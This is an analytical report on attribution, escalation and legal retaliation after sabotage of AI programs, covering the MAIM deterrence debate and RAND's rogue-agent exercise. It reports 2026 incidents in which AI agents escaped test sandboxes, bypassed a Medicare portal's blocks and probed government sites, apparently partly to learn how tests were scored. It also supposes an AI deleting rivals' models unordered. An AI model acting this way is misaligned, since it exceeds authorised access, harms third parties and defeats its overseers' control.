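If the AI acted without orders, there was no plan for its home state to know about. The victim would have to argue that the state knew, or should have known, that the AI was likely to break into other people's networks. The Tallinn Manual accepts that a state can breach the duty if it should have known of the harm. That argument becomes easier to make each time a company reports an intrusion by one of its systems.

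If the home state's president says that the laboratory has saved the world, the statement counts legally as approval, which is not enough to adopt the operation as the state's own act. The leading precedent concerns the militants who seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice did not treat the initial seizure as Iran's act, but it regarded the militants as agents of the Iranian state once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed the occupation and decided that it should continue.

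The deletions are over in one night, so the home state has no occupation to prolong. It could do something similar by taking control of the laboratory's AI and threatening to use it against anyone who tried to rebuild. That would make its legal position much worse, whether or not anybody had ordered the deletions. A speech would not have this effect, but it could easily convince the victim's government that the home state had been involved from the start.

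### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

A month is a long time to wait to learn who was responsible when more attacks may be coming. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how American officials and analysts handled a mass cyberattack before anyone could tell them who was behind it. RAND, an American research organisation, published the results that October.

RAND designed a two-hour exercise for 10 to 16 players and ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The players acted as the president's senior advisers on the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Between 11 and 14 people took part in each run. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other institutions filled the rest. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials.

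In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Other countries reported similar attacks. The US government could not say who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) were responsible for the attack. The agents were spreading through computers worldwide and had begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their aims.

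Players in all four runs discussed who had probably carried out the attack, and their preferred response depended on the answer. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI had done it, they thought the United States would quickly need China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The players saw that they could not do all of this at once, because a government can hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation on computer security.

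The players called some measures "no-regret" responses because they made sense whoever was to blame. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots. But uncertainty about further attacks pushed the players toward more aggressive and preventive action. They wanted ways to trace an AI agent to its owner, tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and deter states that might exploit the crisis.

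After the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the agents, but nobody was sure how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All the groups thought that cooperation with China was now vital and that a back channel for discussing rogue AI should be set up in advance. In two runs, some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

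The exercise is good evidence that experienced people see attribution as decisive, and it identifies choices that a government would have trouble reversing. It can't show how often a real government would choose one response over another. The groups were small and entirely on the American side, and RAND revised the scenario slightly between runs. No one played China's leaders, who would have to decide whether to believe an American request for help. The attack also killed 26 people, which makes it more like the chip case than the deletion case.

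The players also learned from the script, after a week, that the AI agents were uncontrolled. A real victim would have no such reliable source. If an AI acted without orders, the victim would hear this from the laboratory, which has every reason to say it. Smith and colleagues planned further runs in which players might be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly. A run in which the attribution came from the suspect would be closer to the case of an AI acting without orders.

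### The AI-agent intrusions of 2026

In 2026 governments had to deal with intrusions by companies' AI agents that nobody had ordered. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considered the most serious to be the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's live systems, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It thought their main aim had been to find out how the test was scored. Both companies are American, so no foreign government had to ask whether another state had attacked its industry.

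Other developers had similar failures. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported at the time. Meta has also reported that its agents went out of control and attempted breaches, according to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*. The known victims in the Google and Anthropic cases were outside organisations, and these incidents are weaker evidence of how governments react than the Australian one.

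#### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, it turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent bypassed the restrictions, read internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

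The Australian authorities did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and notified them on 10 September, using an email address meant for tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November, reports that staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. It adds that they confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September and that the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

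Even then, the government relied on OpenAI to explain what had happened. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, said officials were not sure of everything the agent had done until a technical meeting with the company on 22 September, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI sau vụ thâm nhập dữ liệu*.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public on 24 September, Australian time. He called it unacceptable and complained to Altman about the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and defence minister, described the access as unauthorised but its impact as "relatively minor". Marles stressed that nobody had asked the agent to do it. The government blamed the company, and no minister suggested that the United States was behind it.

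Australia's legal response was milder than its first statements. In September, Albanese said "There will obviously be legal consequences," as The National's *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says* (2026) reported, and a taskforce was to consider whether anyone had committed a crime. By November, the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent had broken no existing law. When a journalist asked Albanese whether it had, he avoided the question, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

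OpenAI apologised, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that its response had not been good enough. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), he said OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to warn New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. An Anthropic executive told the inquiry that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation logs and found no comparable case on Australian sites.

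On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the affair, but kept the full report secret. It plans to create a regulator that can impose penalties, and is considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a recommendation that departments consider a new offence for a company whose model does harm that the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent". This resembles due diligence, but applies to the developer instead of its home state. Such a law would let a victim government punish a company for something its AI did without orders, without accusing another country.

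#### American government sites

The agents' encounters with American agencies that summer were less serious. Transluce, an AI research laboratory, found that an OpenAI agent had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Another used login details it had found online to reach Census Bureau data that were already public. Agents also posted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission on an online forum. The press reported these incidents in late September, and OpenAI said it had notified the agencies in the preceding weeks.

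OpenAI said none of these incidents was a breach. In statements reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, the financial regulator said it knew of no unauthorised access to nonpublic information, the Commerce Department said the census data were public, and the Education Department said it had found no effect on its systems. But Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who co-chairs the AI caucus, called the activity a loss of human control.

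Transluce also found suspicious activity on the websites of the Justice Department and several state governments but could not firmly connect all of it to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. Technical attribution can therefore remain uncertain even when the suspected company cooperates and has admitted to other incidents.

#### How far the comparison goes

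None of these intrusions was an attempt to halt rivals. The agents in Australia and on the American government sites were looking for information to complete a task. They erased no models and ruined no chips, and the losses were small. Hugging Face is part of the AI industry, but METR's account gives no reason to think the agents were trying to put it out of business. The governments involved were also those of the companies' home country or a close ally. If an AI halted rival programs without orders, a nuclear-armed rival would have lost every frontier model it had and would have much less reason to be patient.

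After a year of disclosures about such incidents, a home state that lets a laboratory give a powerful AI wide access to networks would struggle to claim that it had not foreseen the danger. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that former American officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems by accident.

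### Whether a rival would believe it

A rival state might refuse to believe that a laboratory had acted alone, or that its AI had acted without orders. In the deletion case, the laboratory's home state ends up with the only working frontier models, so it is the obvious suspect. Its denial would prove little, since a guilty government would also deny involvement. The rival may also doubt that any government would leave such a powerful system in private hands without watching it closely. If the rival wrongly accepts the denial, it leaves itself open to a second attack by an enemy it has decided not to deter.

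This argument has some historical support. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States apologised and blamed an outdated map. China's government publicly rejected the explanation and suspended military contacts and human rights talks, but it did not retaliate with force and later accepted compensation. A government can therefore disbelieve that an attack was an accident and still choose a limited response. But the losses in the deletion case would be of a different kind, and they would put China, if it were the rival, at a lasting disadvantage.

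Current suspicions also fall on states. Players in the RAND exercise considered Chinese involvement before they had evidence of who was responsible. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Australia's signals intelligence agency warned that state-backed hackers were using AI to find weaknesses faster. The agency named groups linked to China, Russia and North Korea as having targeted Australia and its allies. If Australian officials had detected the Medicare intrusion themselves in June, with no email from OpenAI, they might well have suspected those countries first.

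There is evidence on the other side, but it comes from easier circumstances. Australia accepted that OpenAI had not intended the intrusion, but it had a confession, a technical briefing and a friendly relationship with the United States, and the stolen data were not sensitive. Russia's state-owned outlet Sputnik could easily have blamed Washington, but its *Australian Prime Minister Says OpenAI Hacked Medicare* (2026) attributed the hack to the company's agent and did not allege American direction. That shows at most that a hostile state's media can repeat such an account when their own country has lost nothing.

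A government that blamed its laboratory's AI for an attack would have sounded absurd before 2026. The claim is now plausible because several companies have reported AI intrusions that nobody ordered, and foreign intelligence services can study those cases. This record is the best reason to expect other governments to at least partly believe the claim. It would also help a government that was lying, because it could order an attack and then describe it as one more failed test.

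A victim state would therefore want to check for itself the AI's instructions, its logs, and the laboratory's messages to officials. Australia needed a meeting with OpenAI's technical staff to understand a minor intrusion by an ally's company. A nuclear-armed rival would need much deeper access to a laboratory that may be doing secret military work and now holds the only surviving frontier models. The home state would have strong reasons to refuse even if it were innocent, and the rival would probably take the refusal as evidence of guilt.

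## Escalation ladders and where sabotage of AI sits on them

Once a victim state has decided whom to blame, it has to choose how hard to hit back, based partly on what the other side might do next. Strategists picture this choice as an escalation ladder, a ranking of hostile steps from least to most severe. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the thesis that states will deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Its ladder for attacks on AI programs puts secret sabotage near the bottom. A victim might put it much higher, so an attacker that relied on the MAIM ranking could start a far bigger conflict than it intended.

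### Kahn's ladder

The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn drew the best-known escalation ladder in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. Five years earlier, according to Prospect, he had written as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union backed away from nuclear war after thirteen days of threats and messages, which suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation one step at a time, at least in its early stages.

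Kahn's ladder has 44 rungs in seven groups, and Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces his descriptions of them. On the lowest rung, one side claims, not quite believably, that it will take harsher steps unless a dispute is settled soon. Rung 7 is retorsion, meaning hostile but lawful acts. Rung 8 covers limited illegal harm, often done in secret. Large conventional fighting begins at rung 12, and the first unmistakably deliberate use of nuclear weapons comes at rung 21. Rung 44 is uncontrolled nuclear war.

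Thresholds separate the groups. A crisis crosses one when people start to believe nuclear war could really happen, and another when someone uses a nuclear weapon. Higher up, there are thresholds for striking the enemy's homeland and for attacking its cities.

A threshold works as a firebreak if both sides recognise it and hesitate to cross it. A Hudson Institute collection of Kahn's writings includes a definition he took from the Pentagon official Alain Enthoven: "a recognizable, qualitative distinction that both combatants can recognize and agree upon". Kahn thought that once a war had begun, the clearest line was between using nuclear weapons and not using them. He also warned that states can seldom restore a custom once someone has broken it, so both sides should want to keep existing thresholds. Researchers have tested experimentally whether the line between cyberattacks and armed force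 is also a firebreak.

A conflict can also grow without anyone using heavier weapons. HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, distinguishes vertical escalation, a rise in the intensity of hostilities, from horizontal escalation, which spreads them to other places, times or domains. An attacker can choose a more sensitive target, such as by moving from a training run to a power plant that supplies a city as well as a data centre. Kahn's "compound escalation" is retaliation in a different region from the original dispute. For example, a victim that could not reach a foreign laboratory might seize ships elsewhere that belong to the laboratory's home state. Each act may be fairly mild, but together they make the crisis much more dangerous.

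### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force by Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, distinguishes three ways a conflict can escalate. In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses the other side's line. In inadvertent escalation, it acts intentionally but does not expect the other side to see the act as crossing a line. Accidental escalation follows from something nobody in charge intended, such as a stray missile.

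The unordered case would be accidental. The quiet case could be inadvertent, if the attacking government assumed that its rival would put up with a disappointing model. In the chip case, the laboratory ruins the chips deliberately but probably does not want to weaken anyone's missile warning. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power. A state may therefore see an attack on it as more escalatory than the attacker intended.

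Truly inadvertent wars, which break out without leaders' approval, are rare, according to an article from the MIT Center for International Studies. This is somewhat reassuring about an operation that no leader ordered, since a government would still have to decide to fight. It is less reassuring about secret sabotage, because leaders who retaliated would be acting deliberately, even if the attacker had never expected them to.

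### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published that March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state, perhaps even by neutralising their nuclear weapons.
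2. Other states could not rely on a promise that it would hold back, so they would regard the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They would be able to disrupt it, because frontier training needs huge data centres that are hard to put underground, and most laboratories have weak security.
4. Each state therefore expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, and this expectation discourages it from making one.

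*Superintelligence Strategy* treats an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems, as the most worrying bid for AI dominance. It argues that a state that started one could pull far ahead of its rivals or lose control of the result.

On the paper's ladder, states begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, such as secretly degrading a rival's training. If that fails, they openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and then bomb them. The last resort is broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. A diagram in the paper puts secretly degraded training on a low rung and a "large scale attack on many datacenters" on the top one.

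According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis, escalating gradually gives the target chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder methods are enough. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that nobody misreads a limited attack as something worse. They also want data centres built far from cities so an attack on them would kill fewer people.

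### Policing or aggression

The MAIM view assumes that the target will absorb the sabotage. It treats sabotage as a kind of policing, in which a state makes a bid for dominance, its rivals damage the project, and the state gives up or negotiates. But the target's government could describe the same events as an unprovoked attack on its most valuable industry, and would then have strong reason to retaliate.

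In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, saying that these critics mistake self-defence for aggression. They argue that the bid for dominance is coercive, whereas sabotage preserves a balance of power. They admit that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect this to change as security officials come to understand the danger. They point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

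Hendrycks and Khoja may be right about where opinion is heading, but a victim will judge the attack by what it believes at the time. The law does not yet support them, since a rival's training run is rarely an imminent armed attack. They also compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, but Iran, unlike the victim in each of the four cases, has no nuclear weapons.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States, as the target of sabotage, could commit in advance to massive retaliation, protect its data centres and hide how far its AI had advanced. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed rules. They note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to a nuclear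 response.

Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar American threat to argue that a red line can deter even if it is vague, because no rival has tested the line by taking down the American power grid. But if the threat of retaliation protects the grid, it could also protect data centres by deterring would-be saboteurs.

In his later essay, Delaney put rough odds on the argument, with China as the saboteur and the United States as the target. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence. He gave a 60% chance that China, if it expected this, would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down to avoid a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but even he leaves a 40% chance that the United States would refuse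 to give in after an attack.

Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to accept a settlement if China also restrained its own AI, but would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own.

The reasoning behind MAIM counts heavily against the operation. In the deletion and chip cases, the laboratory cripples everyone else and keeps its own models and chips. Whatever the laboratory's motives, its victims would see a bid for sole control of frontier AI, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to attack. The laboratory could not appeal to MAIM for protection, because the same reasoning would justify sabotaging it.

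### The quiet case, one rung at a time

The quiet case begins low on both ladders. The attacking government first has to spy on the laboratory, and states spy on one another constantly. It then degrades training, which is covert sabotage on the MAIM ladder and roughly rung 8 on Kahn's. Nobody responds for eight months because nobody has detected the sabotage.

Sabotage that goes unnoticed is a problem for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if all other communication fails, early attacks can signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. But a laboratory that does not know it is under attack gets no such signal, so the sabotage can delay its program without giving its government a reason to change course. They also say that the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody could trace the attack, which is plausible once the target knows the threat exists.

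When the victim finds out, it can protest privately or expel diplomats, both lower on Kahn's ladder than the sabotage. It can also reply on the same rung by secretly degrading the attacker's training. MIRI's critique reports that players often did this to each other in two tabletop exercises about AI competition, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Both the American and the Chinese side kept developing AI, only more slowly, and the situation was stable. Abecassis calls this a limited sample, and the players had no real industry to lose. Still, the exercises are some evidence that rivals could tolerate covert sabotage for a while.

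The victim may have a harder choice than those players had. Its defence ministry was waiting for the next model and might conclude that the attack was aimed at its armed forces. If the victim made the sabotage public, its leaders would look weak unless they responded. A secret reply could also accidentally cut power to a city. The attacker might then answer with an open cyberattack on several data centres, and the victim might bomb a data centre in return or put pressure on the attacker elsewhere, such as at a disputed border.

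Between any two of these steps, the governments would have days or weeks to talk, and either could stop. Neither would have suffered damage it could not repair. The quiet case would therefore probably end low on the ladder, even though the attacker is a government and the laboratory's losses are large.

### The chip case begins near the top

In the chip case, the laboratory skips the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. It makes no demand and gives no warning, and its first act is comparable to the large attack on many data centres at the top of the MAIM diagram. The victims cannot avoid the damage by backing down, because it happens before they know that anyone wants them to. They also have no earlier, milder attack by the laboratory from which to judge its aims.

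On the first day, governments would not know who had carried out the sabotage. A nuclear-armed state whose missile-warning officers had poorer information than usual might well put its forces on higher alert. Kahn put that step on rung 11 of his escalation ladder, after a show of force, a mobilisation and a break in diplomatic relations, so other governments would normally understand the reason for it. Here the alert would come without those earlier steps, and a rival that had lost its own AI chips might take it as a sign that this state was behind the sabotage and was preparing to attack again.

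Kahn described his ladder as a list of options in a "two-sided confrontation". The chip case has victims all over the world, and each chooses its own response. If one decided to strike, there would be a war even if most of the others held back. The attack could also inflame older disputes that some victims have with the home state or with one another. But victims with a shared grievance might agree on sanctions and persuade the angriest among them not to go further.

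After a month, the victims know which laboratory did it. In most crises, a state can calm things down by stopping what it is doing. Here the laboratory has already finished, and the chips will take years to replace, so a promise to stop is worth little to the victims. The laboratory's home state would have to offer something more, such as access to the laboratory's AI or a share of its surviving chips. Kahn observed that one aggressive side is enough to start a quarrel but that it usually takes two to make an agreement, and in this case an agreement would need many more than two parties.

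Further escalation is particularly likely when a state faces a threat to its existence or is at a disadvantage at the current level of conflict, according to an account of Kahn's theory in Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022). Both conditions could hold in the chip case. A victim that had lost its AI chips might fear permanent domination and would have poor prospects in a contest between AI systems, but it would still have its economic power and armed forces. The only step above a large attack on data centres on the MAIM ladder is broader hostilities, so any further escalation would take the conflict outside AI.

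In the deletion case, the attack is just as sudden and also hits several states at once. But nobody has died, and the developers can train new models within a year, so the victims have less reason to take revenge and can take longer to decide how to respond.

### The debate over whether MAIM would work

The operation would be more dangerous than the gradual sabotage that MAIM describes. Critics doubt that even gradual sabotage would produce a stable peace.

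Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot see each other's AI progress well enough for deterrence. He points out that counting chips and data centres can miss improvements in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, which had cost much less to develop than American frontier models. A breakthrough could also come too quickly for a rival to detect, or at one of many scattered laboratories. Spying on all of them would raise tensions, because the same spies could steal the technology.

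These difficulties could lead to both false alarms and missed threats. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service, mistaking this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotaging the project. They could also miss a powerful new model design. If each side feared that the other might make the first mistake, both would have a reason to attack early.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They say that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects, that military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres, and that MAIM would at least add inspections and talks. According to MIRI's critique, this plan is circular, because a state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.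 Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that abandoning MAIM would not remove the danger, but they have not shown that states could get the inspections before somebody made a serious mistake.

An attacker that means to stop all its rivals needs less information, because it does not have to work out which one is closest to superintelligence. But it would also hit many developers who threatened nobody, and their governments would have no reason to see the attack as self-defence.

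A second dispute is about red lines. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney think a state could advance in steps so small that none seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a usable red line, and that states can make it more precise through talks. They add that laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. Abecassis objects that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years.

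Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger argument about vagueness. Delaney makes a similar point in a later essay, that Russia is deterred even though it does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. The victim's red line is just as unclear, though, and it matters more for retaliation. States have not agreed whether erasing a company's models counts as a use of force, so an attacker can't know in advance what response to expect.

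Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. Wildeford and Delaney note that such a state could rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or put its hardware underground. MIRI's critique points out that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Operators might stop a similar attack on AI hardware just by switching off the power. Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that a state loses about as much by halting its AI program in response to a threat as by having it sabotaged, so it has little to lose by continuing.

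Deterrence theory usually calls for threatening a state with a loss greater than losing the program. MIRI's critique distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which would leave a state worse off even if the action succeeded. MAIM relies mainly on denial, which strategists often consider more stable than punishment. Abecassis doubts that sabotage can achieve enough denial and thinks states would have to threaten targets outside AI, which would carry a much greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

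Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM could still be useful against a state that refused to stop, because the state would have to divert money from research to protection and its persistence would show hostile intentions. Other states "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not specify these steps, but on their own ladder, bombing and broader hostilities follow failed cyberattacks. Failed sabotage would therefore increase the pressure to escalate.

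The operation could fail in a similar way if the AI in the deletion case missed some backups. A few developers might be operating again within days, and their governments would have almost the same grievance, better means of responding and a strong suspicion that the attacker would try again.

Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also rely on making the AI industry more resilient.

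### Two sides with different ladders

Kahn called his ladder "a methodological device" for listing a strategist's options, and said that no path up it was inevitable. He also compared escalation to an elevator in a department store, where leaders choose among the options on whichever floor they have reached.

A more serious problem is that the two sides may rank the same steps in a different order. Kahn saw this problem in rung 10 of his own ladder, a dramatic break in diplomatic relations. Such a break traditionally signaled that two countries were close to war. But he thought that if the United States had broken with the Soviet Union as some right-wing Americans wanted, the move might have seemed merely foolish.

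Even people who take MAIM seriously disagree about where sabotage ranks. Hendrycks and colleagues put covert sabotage below open cyberattacks. Delaney puts cyberattacks at the bottom, followed by untraceable physical sabotage, repeated assassinations of leading researchers, missile strikes and finally nuclear weapons. Secretly cutting a data centre's power lines would therefore rank below an open cyberattack on the MAIM ladder but above one on Delaney's.

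A missile strike on a data centre is also hard to place on Kahn's ladder. The weapon puts it near rung 12, with other conventional military action, but the target makes it look more like rung 28, an attack on expensive property inside the enemy's homeland, which Kahn placed above the first use of nuclear weapons. The attacker would stress that the missile was conventional, while the victim would stress where it had landed.

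Governments could settle some of these differences in advance, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope. But each would have to tell its rivals how much sabotage it would tolerate, and it would have good reason to refuse, because they might take the answer as permission to do that much.

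## Political, economic and legal retaliation

A victim state can do considerable damage without attacking anybody, by expelling diplomats, stopping trade, freezing assets and charging people with crimes. Governments hit by hostile cyber operations have usually started with these measures. Their responses have mostly been mild and have seldom stopped the attacker. The victims of an operation against AI would have more reason to respond harshly, and a private laboratory would be easier to hurt than the intelligence services that earlier victims faced.

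### Retorsion and countermeasures

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation. *Countermeasures*, a chapter of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles with commentary, gives examples including embargoes, the withdrawal of voluntary aid and limits on diplomatic contact. Because retorsion needs no legal justification, the victim in the quiet case could use it without publishing secret evidence, and even if its lawyers could not show that the sabotage broke any rule.

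A treaty can require a state to justify the same act. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, have promised one another not to ban exports, with an exception for security interests. A member that stopped selling minerals to the home state would have to argue that the exception applied.

A countermeasure, such as refusing to carry out a treaty or freezing another government's money, would be illegal without an earlier wrong to justify it. The Commission set these conditions:

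- The target must be a state that has broken an obligation to the victim.
- The victim must first demand that this state stop and make amends. It must also announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, but it can take urgent steps without notice, such as freezing assets that the other state might withdraw.
- The aim must be to make the other state comply, and not to punish it.
- The harm must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account how serious the wrong was and what rights are at stake.
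- The measure must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
- The victim may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or endanger diplomats.
- The victim must suspend the measure if the wrong has ended and a court with binding powers is hearing the dispute, unless the other state obstructs the court.

Retaliation can be legally proportionate even if it causes greater losses than the act that provoked it. In the 1970s, France stopped an American airline from changing to a different size of aircraft in London, and the United States responded by ordering a complete suspension of Air France's flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators accepted this economically harsher response in 1978 because an important principle was at stake. But in the Danube dam case, the International Court of Justice ruled against Czechoslovakia, which had responded to Hungary's withdrawal from the project by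 diverting the river. The Court found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource. A victim of the deletions would therefore have a stronger legal case for suspending a trade agreement than for cutting off a shared water supply.

The requirement about aims is harder to meet, because the deletions are already over. The victim could still demand compensation and guarantees against a second operation, and keep its countermeasures in place until it got them. But if the home state did nothing wrong, the victim could use only retorsion against it, along with whatever its own law allowed against the laboratory.

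### Whether other states may join in

Any state can join in through retorsion. States disagree about whether an uninjured state can take countermeasures on behalf of an injured one. Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) explain that the idea appeals to states because they are so unequally equipped to deal with cyberattacks. Estonia was the first to argue for it publicly, in a speech by President Kersti Kaljulaid in May 2019.

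An uninjured state has two possible grounds for joining in countermeasures. One is that the victim has asked for help, whatever rule the attacker broke. The other is that the attacker broke an obligation owed to all states, such as the ban on aggression. François Delerue found in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2025) that governments often confuse the two. By June 2025, 33 states had published views on international law in cyberspace, and only 11 of them had addressed countermeasures by uninjured states.

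| Ground for joining in | Permitted | In favour of allowing it | Not permitted | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim asks for help | Estonia, Ireland, Costa Rica | New Zealand | France, Canada | United Kingdom, Denmark |
| The attacker broke an obligation owed to all states | Ireland, Costa Rica, Poland, Austria, Colombia | Denmark | None | United Kingdom |

China's position paper does not mention countermeasures, and in 2017 a Chinese representative told a UN committee that states should avoid introducing them into cyberspace. If China were the victim of such an operation, it would have to abandon that argument or present its response as retorsion.

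The disagreement would matter most in the quiet case, where only one state is injured and other states might want to help it. In the deletion case, five states have their own claims, but some of the states with the most economic leverage might not be among them, such as the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Dutch government blocked new sales to the home state, though, it could probably defend this as retorsion or under the trade rules' security exception.

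### What earlier victims did, and whether it worked

The closest precedent for the deletion case is NotPetya, a malicious program that spread through Ukrainian tax software in June 2017 and wiped computers in many countries. According to the CyberPeace Institute's *NotPetya Attack*, the program's makers provided no way to recover the data. NotPetya reached American healthcare organisations and the radiation monitors at Chernobyl. In February 2018 the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and Denmark publicly blamed Russia (Segal, *Cyber Week in Review*, 2018).

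An article in The Cipher Brief argued that the accusation would do more harm than good without sanctions, because every country would learn that such an attack would bring only a "strongly worded memo". The following month the United States imposed sanctions on five entities and 19 individuals, partly for interference in its 2016 election, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). The European Union later added asset freezes and travel bans.

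The United States responded more broadly to the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence officers tampered with the company's software to spy on federal agencies and businesses. On 15 April 2021 the United States expelled ten Russian diplomatic staff, imposed sanctions on six technology companies and barred American banks from buying newly issued Russian government bonds. The White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) shows that the package was also a response to election interference, so it is impossible to say how much of it was for the hack.

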